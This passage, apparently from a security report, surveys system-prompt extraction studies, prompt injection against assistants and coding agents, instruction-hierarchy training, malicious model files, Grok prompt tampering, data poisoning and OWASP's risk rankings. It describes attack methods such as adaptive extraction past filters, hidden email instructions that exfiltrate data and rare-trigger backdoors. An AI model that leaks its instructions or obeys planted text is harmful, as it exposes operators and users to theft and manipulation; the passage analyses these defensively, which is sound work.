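| Other text overrides the prompt | No | Those of anyone whose conversation includes the text | In the answer or an attempted action |

The hash check that Kaptein and colleagues propose would catch only a rewritten prompt, because disclosing or overriding a prompt leaves the stored text unchanged. A model that follows a rewritten prompt is working as its developer intended, so making the model more obedient doesn't help. Preventing harmful rewrites depends on who can edit the prompt and who reviews the edit, as real cases such as xAI's Grok show. Disclosure and overriding depend much more on how the model behaves, and researchers have measured both.

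### One sequence of tokens

When an employee asks a question, the model computes the probability of each possible next token from everything in front of it:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid s_1, \dots, s_j,\; d_1, \dots, d_k,\; q_1, \dots, q_m)$$

The tokens *s* come from the system prompt, *d* from the retrieved documents and *q* from the question. Developers put special markers between the parts, but those markers are tokens too. In training, the model learns to give more weight to whatever follows the system marker. This is only a learned tendency, so an instruction among the *d* tokens can still influence the answer more than the system prompt does.

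The same design makes disclosure possible. The model needs the tokens of the system prompt to follow it, so it can also repeat them.

Vassilev and colleagues compared prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls that comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. A language model has no separate input of this kind.

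### Checking that a recovered prompt is real

A chatbot that seems to reveal its prompt may have made the text up. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, avoided this problem by trying to extract prompts they already knew. They gave 853 prompts from three collections to 11 models and sent up to 105 attack queries per prompt. Attacking one prompt cost less than $1 on GPT-4.

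They counted a recovery as exact if the result contained every sentence of the prompt. For an approximate recovery, they looked for the longest series of tokens that appeared in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and required that

$$\frac{\text{tokens in the longest shared series}}{\text{tokens in the prompt}} \ge 0.9$$

An attacker who recovered 180 tokens of a 200-token prompt would just meet this standard. The table gives average success rates for four of the models.

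| Model | Exact recovery | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |

A real attacker doesn't have the true prompt for comparison, but can check whether different attempts produce the same text. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to use this agreement to predict whether an attempt had succeeded. When it rated an attempt as successful, it was right more than 90% of the time for most target models and 80% of the time for Alpaca-7B.

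The researchers also extracted consistent prompts from Bard, Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude 3. The text extracted from Claude 3 closely matched a public version of its prompt, except for three missing sentences and one extra. Attempts in several languages gave the same result, so the researchers thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt since publishing it.

In the same study, the researchers tested a filter that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the service's prompt. It stopped the original attack completely on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers then adapted the attack to the filter and tried it on three open models. They recovered about 72% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, 35% from Vicuna-33B and almost none from Alpaca-7B. The filter worked best on Alpaca-7B, the least capable of the three, because the adapted attack needed a model that could follow more complicated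 requests.

Prompt length made some difference in later tests on GPT-4. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports extraction success rates of about 99% for short prompts and 87% for long ones.

### Leaks from deployed applications

Many developers build applications by writing a system prompt for someone else's model. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) tested such applications built on ChatGPT and found that between 88.54% and 95.31% leaked their prompts, depending on the category.

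Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. Where possible, they asked developers to confirm leaks. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of ten attempts with the same query returned consistent content and two researchers independently agreed that it was the prompt. By these criteria, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their prompts, with rates from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms.

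About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions in their prompts against revealing them. That percentage alone doesn't show how well such instructions work, because it leaves out the applications that didn't leak. But it does allow a lower bound. About 553 applications leaked despite the instructions, and only 136 of the 1,200 didn't leak. Even if all 136 had the instructions, the share of protected applications that leaked would be

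$$\frac{553}{553 + 136} \approx 80\%$$

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A model computes a score *z* for each token and converts the scores into shares:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential magnifies small differences. If there were only two tokens, one in the protective instruction with a score of 2 and one in the attacker's request with a score of 4, their shares of attention would be 12% and 88%. Raising the request's score to 5 would reduce the instruction's share to 5%. The researchers found that attention moved away from the protective instruction and towards the request during the first part of the answer, which they call attention drift.

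Their own defence, AREA, adds a short string of learned numbers after the protective instruction to draw attention back to it. They report that it prevented leaks about as well as the best existing defences and kept applications over 33% more usable on average. Among the other defences they tested, extra instructions left applications usable but gave limited protection, while stronger methods made applications less useful. AREA's success fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the learned numbers might reduce leaks in some other way. AREA requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary text interface can't use it.

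### What newer models reveal

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that an automated agent had extracted prompts from all 41 commercial models tested. The study counted an extraction as successful if a model's answers had an average similarity to one another of at least 0.7. Only 2% of the extractions were word for word, while 29% were detailed descriptions and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines.

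Consistency is weaker evidence here than it was for Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, who looked for agreement on the wording. A model can repeatedly give the same general description of itself without having read it in a prompt. Of the 41 models, 11 named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one.

Zheng and colleagues checked some results against known texts. The prompt they extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published. They also put their own prompts into four models, with and without protective instructions, and measured how closely the extracted text matched them.

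| Model | No protection | Instruction not to reveal the prompt | Detailed guidance on known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The simple instruction made little difference except on Grok, and Claude's score rose slightly. The detailed guidance lowered all four scores, but none fell below 0.5. These scores measure similarity of meaning using embeddings, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean the attacker recovered 60% of the prompt. Two unrelated system prompts might also score well above zero, because both tell an assistant how to behave.

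The 2023 and 2026 results can't be read as a trend because one study counted recovered words and the other compared meanings. The newer models still disclosed a good deal about their instructions, though usually in paraphrase. A paraphrase may be enough for an attacker who wants to know what an assistant is allowed to do, but an attacker who wants a password needs the exact text.

### From system prompts to hidden context

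OWASP listed "System Prompt Leakage" as a risk in 2025, then replaced it with "Hidden Context Exposure" in a new list published in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The security company Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the new entry covers all hidden context, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. A company that protected only its system prompt could still reveal, for instance, which tools its assistant can use to approve expenses.

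OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that worsens other weaknesses, with severity ranging from informational to critical. It advises developers to assume that attackers can discover hidden context. According to an SC Media summary produced with OWASP, developers should also keep passwords and access tokens out of that context and never rely on it as the only control over what users may do.

Access secrets appeared in only 1.6% of the leaked prompts that Yang and colleagues collected, or about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the developer's key to a paid map service. Anyone who extracted that prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. The developer could have kept the key in the software that calls the map service, where the model never reads it.

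### Prompts that anyone can read

Some developers publish their system prompts. xAI has put Grok's prompts on GitHub, and the open source code of Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI includes their prompts. Extracting the published text from these products does no additional harm.

A leak can harm other developers even if the prompt contains no passwords. All the leaked prompts in Yang and colleagues' study described how the application did its job, which could help a competitor copy it. That matters to a business whose product is mostly a prompt, but hardly to the company with the leave assistant, because its competitors have their own leave policies.

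Disclosure can also help someone plan an attack. Suppose the company's prompt says the assistant should approve expense claims under €20 without asking for a receipt. An employee who reads this knows how to cheat, although most people wouldn't call the rule a secret. The company could try to keep the rule hidden, but having the expense system check receipts at random would still work after a leak.

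Zheng and colleagues describe prompt extraction as reconnaissance for a larger attack, but they test only extraction, so their experiments don't show how much a leaked prompt helps later attacks. Yang and colleagues point to a reported flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent, where knowing the prompt could help an attacker misuse a tool to steal configuration files. Hiding the prompt would not have fixed the flaw, because the tool itself had too little protection.

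Publishing a system prompt also lets outsiders look for objectionable instructions and notice when the text changes. This works only if the published copy is the one in use. The Claude 3 comparison shows how hard that is to check from outside, since the researchers could only guess why four sentences differed.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Reading a prompt doesn't change anyone's answers, but overriding it does. One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the order that OpenAI uses:

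$$\text{system} \succ \text{developer} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{tool}$$

OpenAI reserves the top rank for its own instructions. The instructions that the company in the example calls its system prompt would have the developer's rank, and a retrieved document would usually arrive as tool output.

The rule works by narrowing down the acceptable answers, one source at a time from the highest rank to the lowest. Write $A_0$ for all possible answers and $S_i$ for those that satisfy the instructions from source *i*. Each source normally shrinks the set:

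$$A_i = A_{i-1} \cap S_i$$

If that would leave no answer at all, the model ignores the conflicting instructions from that source, and $A_i$ stays the same as $A_{i-1}$.

If the company asks for answers under 100 words and an employee asks for French, the model should write fewer than 100 words in French. If a document then contains an instruction to write 500 words, the model can't follow all three instructions, so it should ignore the one in the document.

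Taken literally, the formula lets some attacks through. A planted instruction to recommend a certain hotel doesn't conflict with anything the company or employee said, so the model would follow it. In practice, OpenAI also tests whether models resist instructions in outside content that go beyond the user's request. Document D, the false leave policy, contains no instruction, so it gets through either way. If somebody rewrites the company's prompt, a model that ranks instructions well will follow the altered version more reliably than one that ranks them poorly.

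Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to apply the ranking of instructions. Each exercise had a simple high-ranking instruction, such as to keep a number secret, and a small program that checked whether the answer obeyed it. Another model wrote a conflicting message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it to be more effective. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward for obeying the high-ranking instruction. A model could score well by refusing everything, so the researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

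| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance in 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Correct handling of system–developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 46% | 40% |

The training cut human attackers' success rate by about two-thirds, from 36.2% to 11.8%, but it also worsened the chat results in the last two rows. OpenAI lists these alongside the science and mathematics test scores under the heading "No capability regressions", which fits only the test scores.

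Other researchers vary the training examples or adjust particular parts of the model. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce the two possible answers. The model then learns to prefer one answer over the other, without anyone having to write or judge the answers by hand.

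### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Developers can also mark which parts of the input are data, for example by putting a retrieved document between tags. David C cites work at Microsoft in which marking made injection harder. But the marks are part of the same token sequence as the data, so the model can still follow instructions inside the marked text.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by users succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests in August 2026. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in emails, web pages and files, succeeded 3.77% of the time.

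The success rate also depends on how many times an attacker can try. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The last column below shows what the success rate would be if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
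|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Repeating an attack helps with the vulnerable tasks but does little for the rest.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with additional safeguards. A good result in one setting may therefore not apply to a company's own.

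Newer models resist attacks much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks succeeded about 18 times less often. Resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. OpenAI generated these tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker from the same programme that OpenAI uses in training, so they may resemble the attacks the model was trained on. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

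Anthropic's models have improved as well. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that its Gray Swan rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on that kind of test. The browser result is still compatible with a small failure rate, since a model that failed in 2.3% of similar scenarios would have about a 5% chance of passing all 129. The two companies' figures come from separate tests, possibly with different safeguards, so they don't show whose model is safer.

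Adaptive testing, in which researchers adjust their attacks to a particular defence, has defeated many published defences.

### The NCSC's argument

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Models don't inherently distinguish instructions from data, and training, marking and detection only approximate that distinction. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer permissions can trick into using its own. It therefore advises developers to reduce the chance of an attack and limit what a successful one can do.

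The later results from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that training can help considerably, which David C didn't deny. A parameterised query blocks every input of a certain kind, including inputs nobody has thought of, whereas a defence's 99.79% success rate covers only the attacks in a test. At that rate, about 21 of 10,000 similar attacks would still succeed, and a better attacker might succeed more often. David C's argument is about how current models work, so it doesn't rule out building one with a real boundary between instructions and data.

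To limit the damage, David C recommends safeguards outside the model and passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to approve expenses or open staff records, whatever instructions the email contained. The rule is hard to apply when a task requires both reading outsiders' text and using privileges they lack, as when an assistant has to read suppliers' invoices and pay them. The company could require a person to approve each payment. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the company can't accept the remaining risk.

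## Incidents and vulnerability records from deployed systems

In the experiments, the researchers knew what they had altered, but when a deployed system misbehaves, often only its operator can find out why, and the operator may not want to publish the cause. In some public cases, an attacker or an employee altered a system. In others, researchers showed that somebody could have done so, and the operator fixed the flaw before any known harm.

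### Model files that run code

Loading a model checkpoint can do damage before anyone queries the model. For years, developers commonly saved models in pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and an attacker can add instructions that run other programs when someone loads the file.

A model file can contain malicious code that runs when the file is loaded. The weights in such a file may be sound, so a search for backdoors in them could find nothing. A company that loads the model to test it has already run the attacker's code. Safer formats avoid this by storing only the weights.

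In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024), the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face. One connected the user's computer to an outside server, which would have let whoever ran the server control the computer. JFrog set up a decoy machine that connected to the server, but it received no commands, and the connection ended about a day later.

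The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and JFrog thought the uploader might have been a researcher. The code could have given a stranger control of a computer, but JFrog identified no victim. At the time, Hugging Face scanned uploads for dangerous code and labelled suspicious files as unsafe, but still let people download them.

### Miasma and the files that coding agents trust

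Coding agents automatically read some files in a software project, including settings and standing instructions. *The Config File Your Agent Loads Automatically Is the Next Attack Surface* (Callahan, 2026) reports that an attack called Miasma exploited this in June 2026. The attacker used a contributor's compromised account to add files to a Microsoft project on GitHub. The files targeted four coding tools and all led to the same program, which ran as soon as a developer opened the project and collected credentials such as passwords and access keys.

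The same account had been involved in an attack on a related Microsoft software package 17 days earlier. That attack required developers to install the package, whereas in June they only had to open the altered project.

Callahan reports that Miasma infected more than 113 repositories (software projects stored on GitHub) across dozens of accounts. The article's subheading also says Miasma disabled 73 Microsoft repositories, but according to the article's text, GitHub disabled them in a 105-second automated sweep. The 73 therefore measures GitHub's response, and some of those repositories may not have contained the malicious files.

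These figures need confirmation. Forkast, the site that published the article, describes Callahan as a "Forkast mind", which suggests that Callahan is an AI writer. The article quotes neither Microsoft nor GitHub. It also gives no number of stolen credentials or affected developers, so the amount of harm is unknown.

Callahan argues that defences against prompt injection can't stop this kind of attack because it takes effect before the agent processes a request. That is right for the part that ran a program directly, since it didn't rely on manipulating a model. Action-level governance would have missed that part too, because the agent had not attempted an action. Ordinary protections could still have helped, such as opening the project on an isolated machine that held no credentials.

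Callahan mentions two related cases from public lists of software flaws, one in the coding agent Claude Code and one in the code editor Cursor, where somebody could change a tool's configuration after the user had approved it. Such an entry establishes that a weakness existed, but not that anyone used it.

### System prompts at xAI and McKinsey

The best-documented system prompt changes are those to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users publicly on the social network X. Grok misbehaved conspicuously three times in 2025, and xAI or its staff explained each case.

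| When | What changed | What users saw | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A new instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Grok revealed the instruction when people asked about its prompt | An employee added it without approval |
| May | A new instruction to give a specific response on a political topic | Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects | Somebody made an unauthorised change and got around the review process |
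| July | A software update brought old instructions back into use | Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler | The update made Grok imitate extremist posts, and it stayed in place for 16 hours |

In the February and May cases, an insider rewrote a prompt. xAI has not publicly identified the person responsible for the May change, so any account of the motive is speculation. The July case caused at least as much offence, but xAI described it as a faulty update rather than tampering.

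After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Preventing unreviewed changes addresses the cause most directly, because somebody had bypassed the existing review process. The hash check that Kaptein and colleagues propose could also have caught the change.

Users noticed all three problems because Grok answers in public and the changes were crude. If somebody had told a company's private assistant to recommend one supplier slightly more often, each employee would have seen only a few answers, and none would have looked strange.

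In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall reported that its automated agent had broken into the database of Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey, through a part of the service that required no login. The flaw was an ordinary SQL injection. CodeWall said the database held 46.5 million chat messages and Lilli's system prompts, which the agent could have rewritten.

CodeWall did not say that it had rewritten any, so it demonstrated access but did not report altering answers. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It also said an outside forensic firm had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. The two accounts aren't necessarily in conflict, since CodeWall described what its agent could reach and McKinsey described what anyone did reach, but outsiders can't check the records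 behind either.

### EchoLeak and open vector stores

Many more people may be able to write to a retrieval store than its operator realises. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, can search a user's email, so anyone who can email that user can add to the material Copilot searches.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that it had reported to Microsoft. An outsider could send a user an email containing hidden instructions. If the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow the instructions. Private information from the user's other documents could then leave the company through a web address in the answer, without the user clicking anything.

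Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw as critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It said that no customers had been affected. The weakness was demonstrated in a product that many companies used, but no theft has been confirmed. The stored system prompt and the model weights didn't change.

In August 2024 the company Legit Security reported finding about 30 vector store servers with corporate or private data that anyone on the internet could read without a password. The data included private emails, customers' personal details, financial records and job applicants' CVs. Legit also warned that an intruder might alter or delete data in such a store.

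That report confirms exposure, but it doesn't show that a criminal copied the data or that anyone planted a false document. Reading a store doesn't change it and may leave no trace if the operator doesn't keep access logs. An altered entry might be easier to find, but only if the operator has a trusted copy to compare it with.

### Intent and effect on the open web

When people publish text for developers' crawlers to collect, intent is fairly easy to document and effect very hard to measure.

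The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published more than 3 million articles a year. The sites were awkward to use and seemed to attract few human readers, so the organisation suggested they might be meant for search engines and AI crawlers.

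That is an inference about motive. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who has produced pro-Russian disinformation, gave more direct evidence in January 2025, when he told a meeting there that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but not what the operators of the Pravda sites intended.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked each of ten chatbots three questions about each of 15 false claims that the network had spread. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim.

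This is evidence that the claims reached users, but not that anyone had successfully poisoned training data. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and some of the answers linked to articles from the network, so even a chatbot trained on clean data could give such an answer. NewsGuard's choice of questions also matters, because people rarely ask about an obscure false claim unless they have already heard it.

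A second study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found much less. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% contained disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly on subjects with little coverage from reliable sources, so the researchers thought gaps in the available information explained them better than deliberate manipulation of the models.

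Both explanations can be partly true. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many such gaps, whether or not its operators are thinking of chatbots. To show that the articles affect a model through training, researchers would need to turn off web search and compare the model with a version trained without them. Graf and colleagues made such a comparison with their own planted text, but outsiders can't do it with a commercial model.

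TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a protest movement that openly aims to feed misleading or corrupted material to future AI models. Its members hope that developers will collect enough of it to make chatbots unreliable and less useful.

Their stated aim is good evidence of what they intend, but it doesn't show that they have had any effect. Experiments by Halder and colleagues suggest that their goal is also difficult, because making a model worse at everything takes a large share of poisoned text.

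In Banerjee's example, jailbreak prompts that Grok 4 picked up from public posts reportedly affected the model, although there was no apparent intent to poison it.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Individual cases can't show which problems are common. For its 2026 list of risks to applications built on language models, OWASP tried to find out by comparing a vote of practitioners with a large collection of records. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement.

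ReversingLabs, a software security company, says its team gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. The team built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk. The classifiers could sort 6,639 of them, or 86%. The other 1,075 didn't contain enough detail.

The vote counts for three quarters of an item's position and the incident data for one quarter. If both are scores between 0 and 1, the combination is

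$$S = 0.75V + 0.25D$$

where *V* is the score from the vote and *D* the score from the incident data. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they didn't want a single noisy year of data to overrule hundreds of practitioners.

The table gives the order that Invicti lists.

| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
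| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

"Excessive agency" means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. "Unbounded consumption" covers attacks and faults that run up large computing bills or make a service unavailable.

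Data and model poisoning fell one place because excessive agency overtook it. Hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses also fell one place each, because two categories overtook them and improper output handling dropped below them. Rankings are relative, so these drops don't show that any of the three problems became less common.

The categories also overlap. SC Media reports that the supply chain entry includes third-party models, training data and adapters that have been poisoned, tampered with or replaced. A company that downloads a backdoored checkpoint could reasonably report it under either supply chain or poisoning.

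A similar problem affects hidden context and vector weaknesses. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a software developer's Chinese-language guide to the list, describes a diagram from the OWASP document that sorts risks by their role in an attack. The diagram places both weaknesses mainly among the amplifiers, which make another attack worse. If somebody uses a weak vector store to steal customer records, the person classifying the incident might file it under information disclosure. The weaknesses' eighth and ninth places on the list may therefore understate how often they contribute to incidents.

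Some of the data may also not describe actual incidents. Vulnerability databases record exploitable flaws, including some that researchers reported privately and developers fixed before any known attack. EchoLeak has an entry in CVE, the best-known list of this kind, although Microsoft said no customers were harmed. The security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that the incident data shows what has caused real-world harm. That is probably true of many records, but the collection can't establish it for all of them because it draws partly on vulnerability databases.

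The two measures disagreed most over misinformation, which the vote put near the bottom and the incident data near the top. It still rose only from ninth to seventh. With three quarters of the weight on the vote, the formula makes this unsurprising. A category with a vote score of 0.1 and the highest possible incident score would get

$$0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.325$$

whereas one with the highest possible vote score and no incidents at all would get 0.75. These scores are made up, but they show how little the records alone can do to a category's position.

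OWASP's ranking therefore mainly reflects professional opinion, which can be useful because practitioners know about attacks that never reach a public database. But poisoning's fifth place doesn't mean it was the fifth most common type of recorded incident.

### First in the vote, outside the top ten in the records

Prompt injection ranked higher in the practitioner vote than in the incident data, the reverse of misinformation. Practitioners voted it the greatest risk for the third edition in a row, but incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

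OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count is low because companies spend money and effort on stopping attacks, and the danger would become visible if they no longer did.

It isn't clear how much this explanation influenced the ranking. Invicti calls it the main reason that prompt injection kept first place, while ReversingLabs reports that the weights decided every position. A simple average of ranks wouldn't have produced the result. Suppose that information disclosure came second in both the vote and the data, and that prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh in the data. Then prompt injection would get

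$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

and information disclosure would get 2. The lower number is better, so information disclosure would have come first. Prompt injection can still win if the formula uses scores, because a large lead in the vote would then count for more than one place. In that case the defence effect would help to interpret the ranking without having determined it.

Defences could well keep incident counts down. Companies restrict what their models can do, filter outside text and use models trained to resist injection. OpenAI and Anthropic both report large improvements in tests. But some of the best results, such as those for GPT-6 Astra, came after OWASP published its list, so they can't explain the counts behind it.

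Other evidence fits the explanation less well. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". Steve Wilson, who founded the project behind the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques were improving faster than models were learning to detect them. If so, one would expect successful attacks to become more common, unless companies are getting better at limiting the damage.

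An injection that succeeds but can't reach any useful tool does no harm, and a company may never report it. OWASP's explanation could therefore still be right, but because of the restrictions around the model rather than the model's ability to resist being fooled. This is consistent with OWASP's advice that developers assume somebody will eventually fool the model.

Heavy spending on defence doesn't always produce a low count. Companies have spent heavily for decades on preventing information disclosure, yet it ranks as a leading problem in both the vote and the records. Something else about prompt injection probably makes it less likely to appear in the records.

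Vulnerability databases have never been complete, so their counts may reflect under-reporting. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, criticised a news story about a surge in SQL injection for relying on data from CVE, which doesn't promise to cover every public disclosure. The criticism is more than ten years old and concerns a different flaw, but the number of records can still change because people report or collect them differently.

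These databases also suit some problems better than others, because a typical entry lists a product, the affected versions and a fix. Prompt injection arises from the way language models process text, so it often has no single faulty line of code and no complete fix. A company that misconfigures its own assistant may have no product to report. The same is true of Lilli, an internal system that customers can't install or update.

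New reporting rules close only part of this gap. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is …* that the act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. The duty also began after OWASP published its list. Manufacturers send these reports to national authorities, so many may never appear in a public database.

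Classification could lower the prompt injection count further. EchoLeak began with an injected instruction and would have ended with leaked data. A classifier that assigned each record to one category might reasonably label it information disclosure. If many records are like this one, prompt injection could be a common cause of incidents and still look rare in the totals.

The number of records alone can't separate better defences from poor reporting. It depends on three quantities:

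$$\text{records} = \text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{reporting rate}$$

The next table uses made-up figures to show how two very different situations could give the same count.

| | Strong defences, good reporting | Weak defences, poor reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that succeeds | 0.1% | 5% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 5,000 |
| Share of successes that reaches a public database | 50% | 1% |
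| Public records | 50 | 50 |

Counting attempts would help a little. Callahan cites a report by the security company Check Point that found a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injection payloads between March and May 2026. But this figure counts texts that could attack a model, many of which may have had no effect, and it covers only part of the period of OWASP's incidents.

A better test would compare companies with strong and weak defences that report incidents in the same way. If the defence effect is the main cause, the companies with weak defences should have many more successful attacks. Regular audits could provide a second check by finding unreported attacks. Without such evidence, OWASP's explanation and under-reporting are both plausible, and both could contribute.

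Some of the people explaining the figures also have a commercial interest in them. Wilson works for Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises readers to keep both roles in mind. Many of the companies commenting on the list sell protection against the risks in it. The defence effect could still be real, but it is a convenient explanation for these companies because customers can read a low count as proof that their spending worked and a high count as proof that they need to spend more.

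### Why silent poisoning rarely gets a record

Poisoning is even less likely than prompt injection to be recorded in a public database. Someone has to notice a problem, trace it to altered data or weights, and report it in enough detail for others to classify it. An attacker who plants a hidden backdoor tries to keep anyone from noticing the problem.

The employee who asks about leave and is told "30 days" because of document D may never find out that the answer is wrong. If the personnel department later corrects it, the obvious explanation is that the assistant made a mistake, as language models often do. A report of the case would probably be filed under misinformation unless somebody checked which document the assistant had retrieved and who had put it there.

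Poisoning could have caused some of the many misinformation incidents, but possibly very few, since models often make mistakes without it. The records can't show how many if nobody investigated the causes. Some poisoning cases may also be among the 1,075 records that OWASP's team couldn't classify, because an unexplained case would look like a vague complaint about strange answers.

A backdoored checkpoint is even harder to trace. In the earlier example, the agent misbehaved in one task in 5,000. An engineer who repeated the failed task without the trigger would see normal behaviour and might blame chance. An engineer who did suspect the model would have to rely on detection methods that often miss backdoors, or ask a developer who may not have kept the training data.

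The known cases have features that made them easier to discover. A scanner could find the malicious code in JFrog's model files, Grok made bizarre statements in public, and researchers went looking for the flaws in Copilot and Lilli. The sample therefore over-represents conspicuous failures and weaknesses that outsiders can test. It contains few examples of what a patient attacker would want, such as a small change in the answers on one subject.

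Many of the less noticeable cases also don't fit well in vulnerability databases. Vector store software works as intended when it retrieves a false page from a company's folder as the closest match, so the false page isn't a software flaw. Poisoned web text isn't a fault in a particular version of a product, and the developer can't remove it from a finished model with an ordinary software update.

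A legal duty to report incidents would help only where the operator knows that an incident has occurred. Under the European rules, for example, a manufacturer must report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

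## Controls over data, models, retrieval stores and prompts

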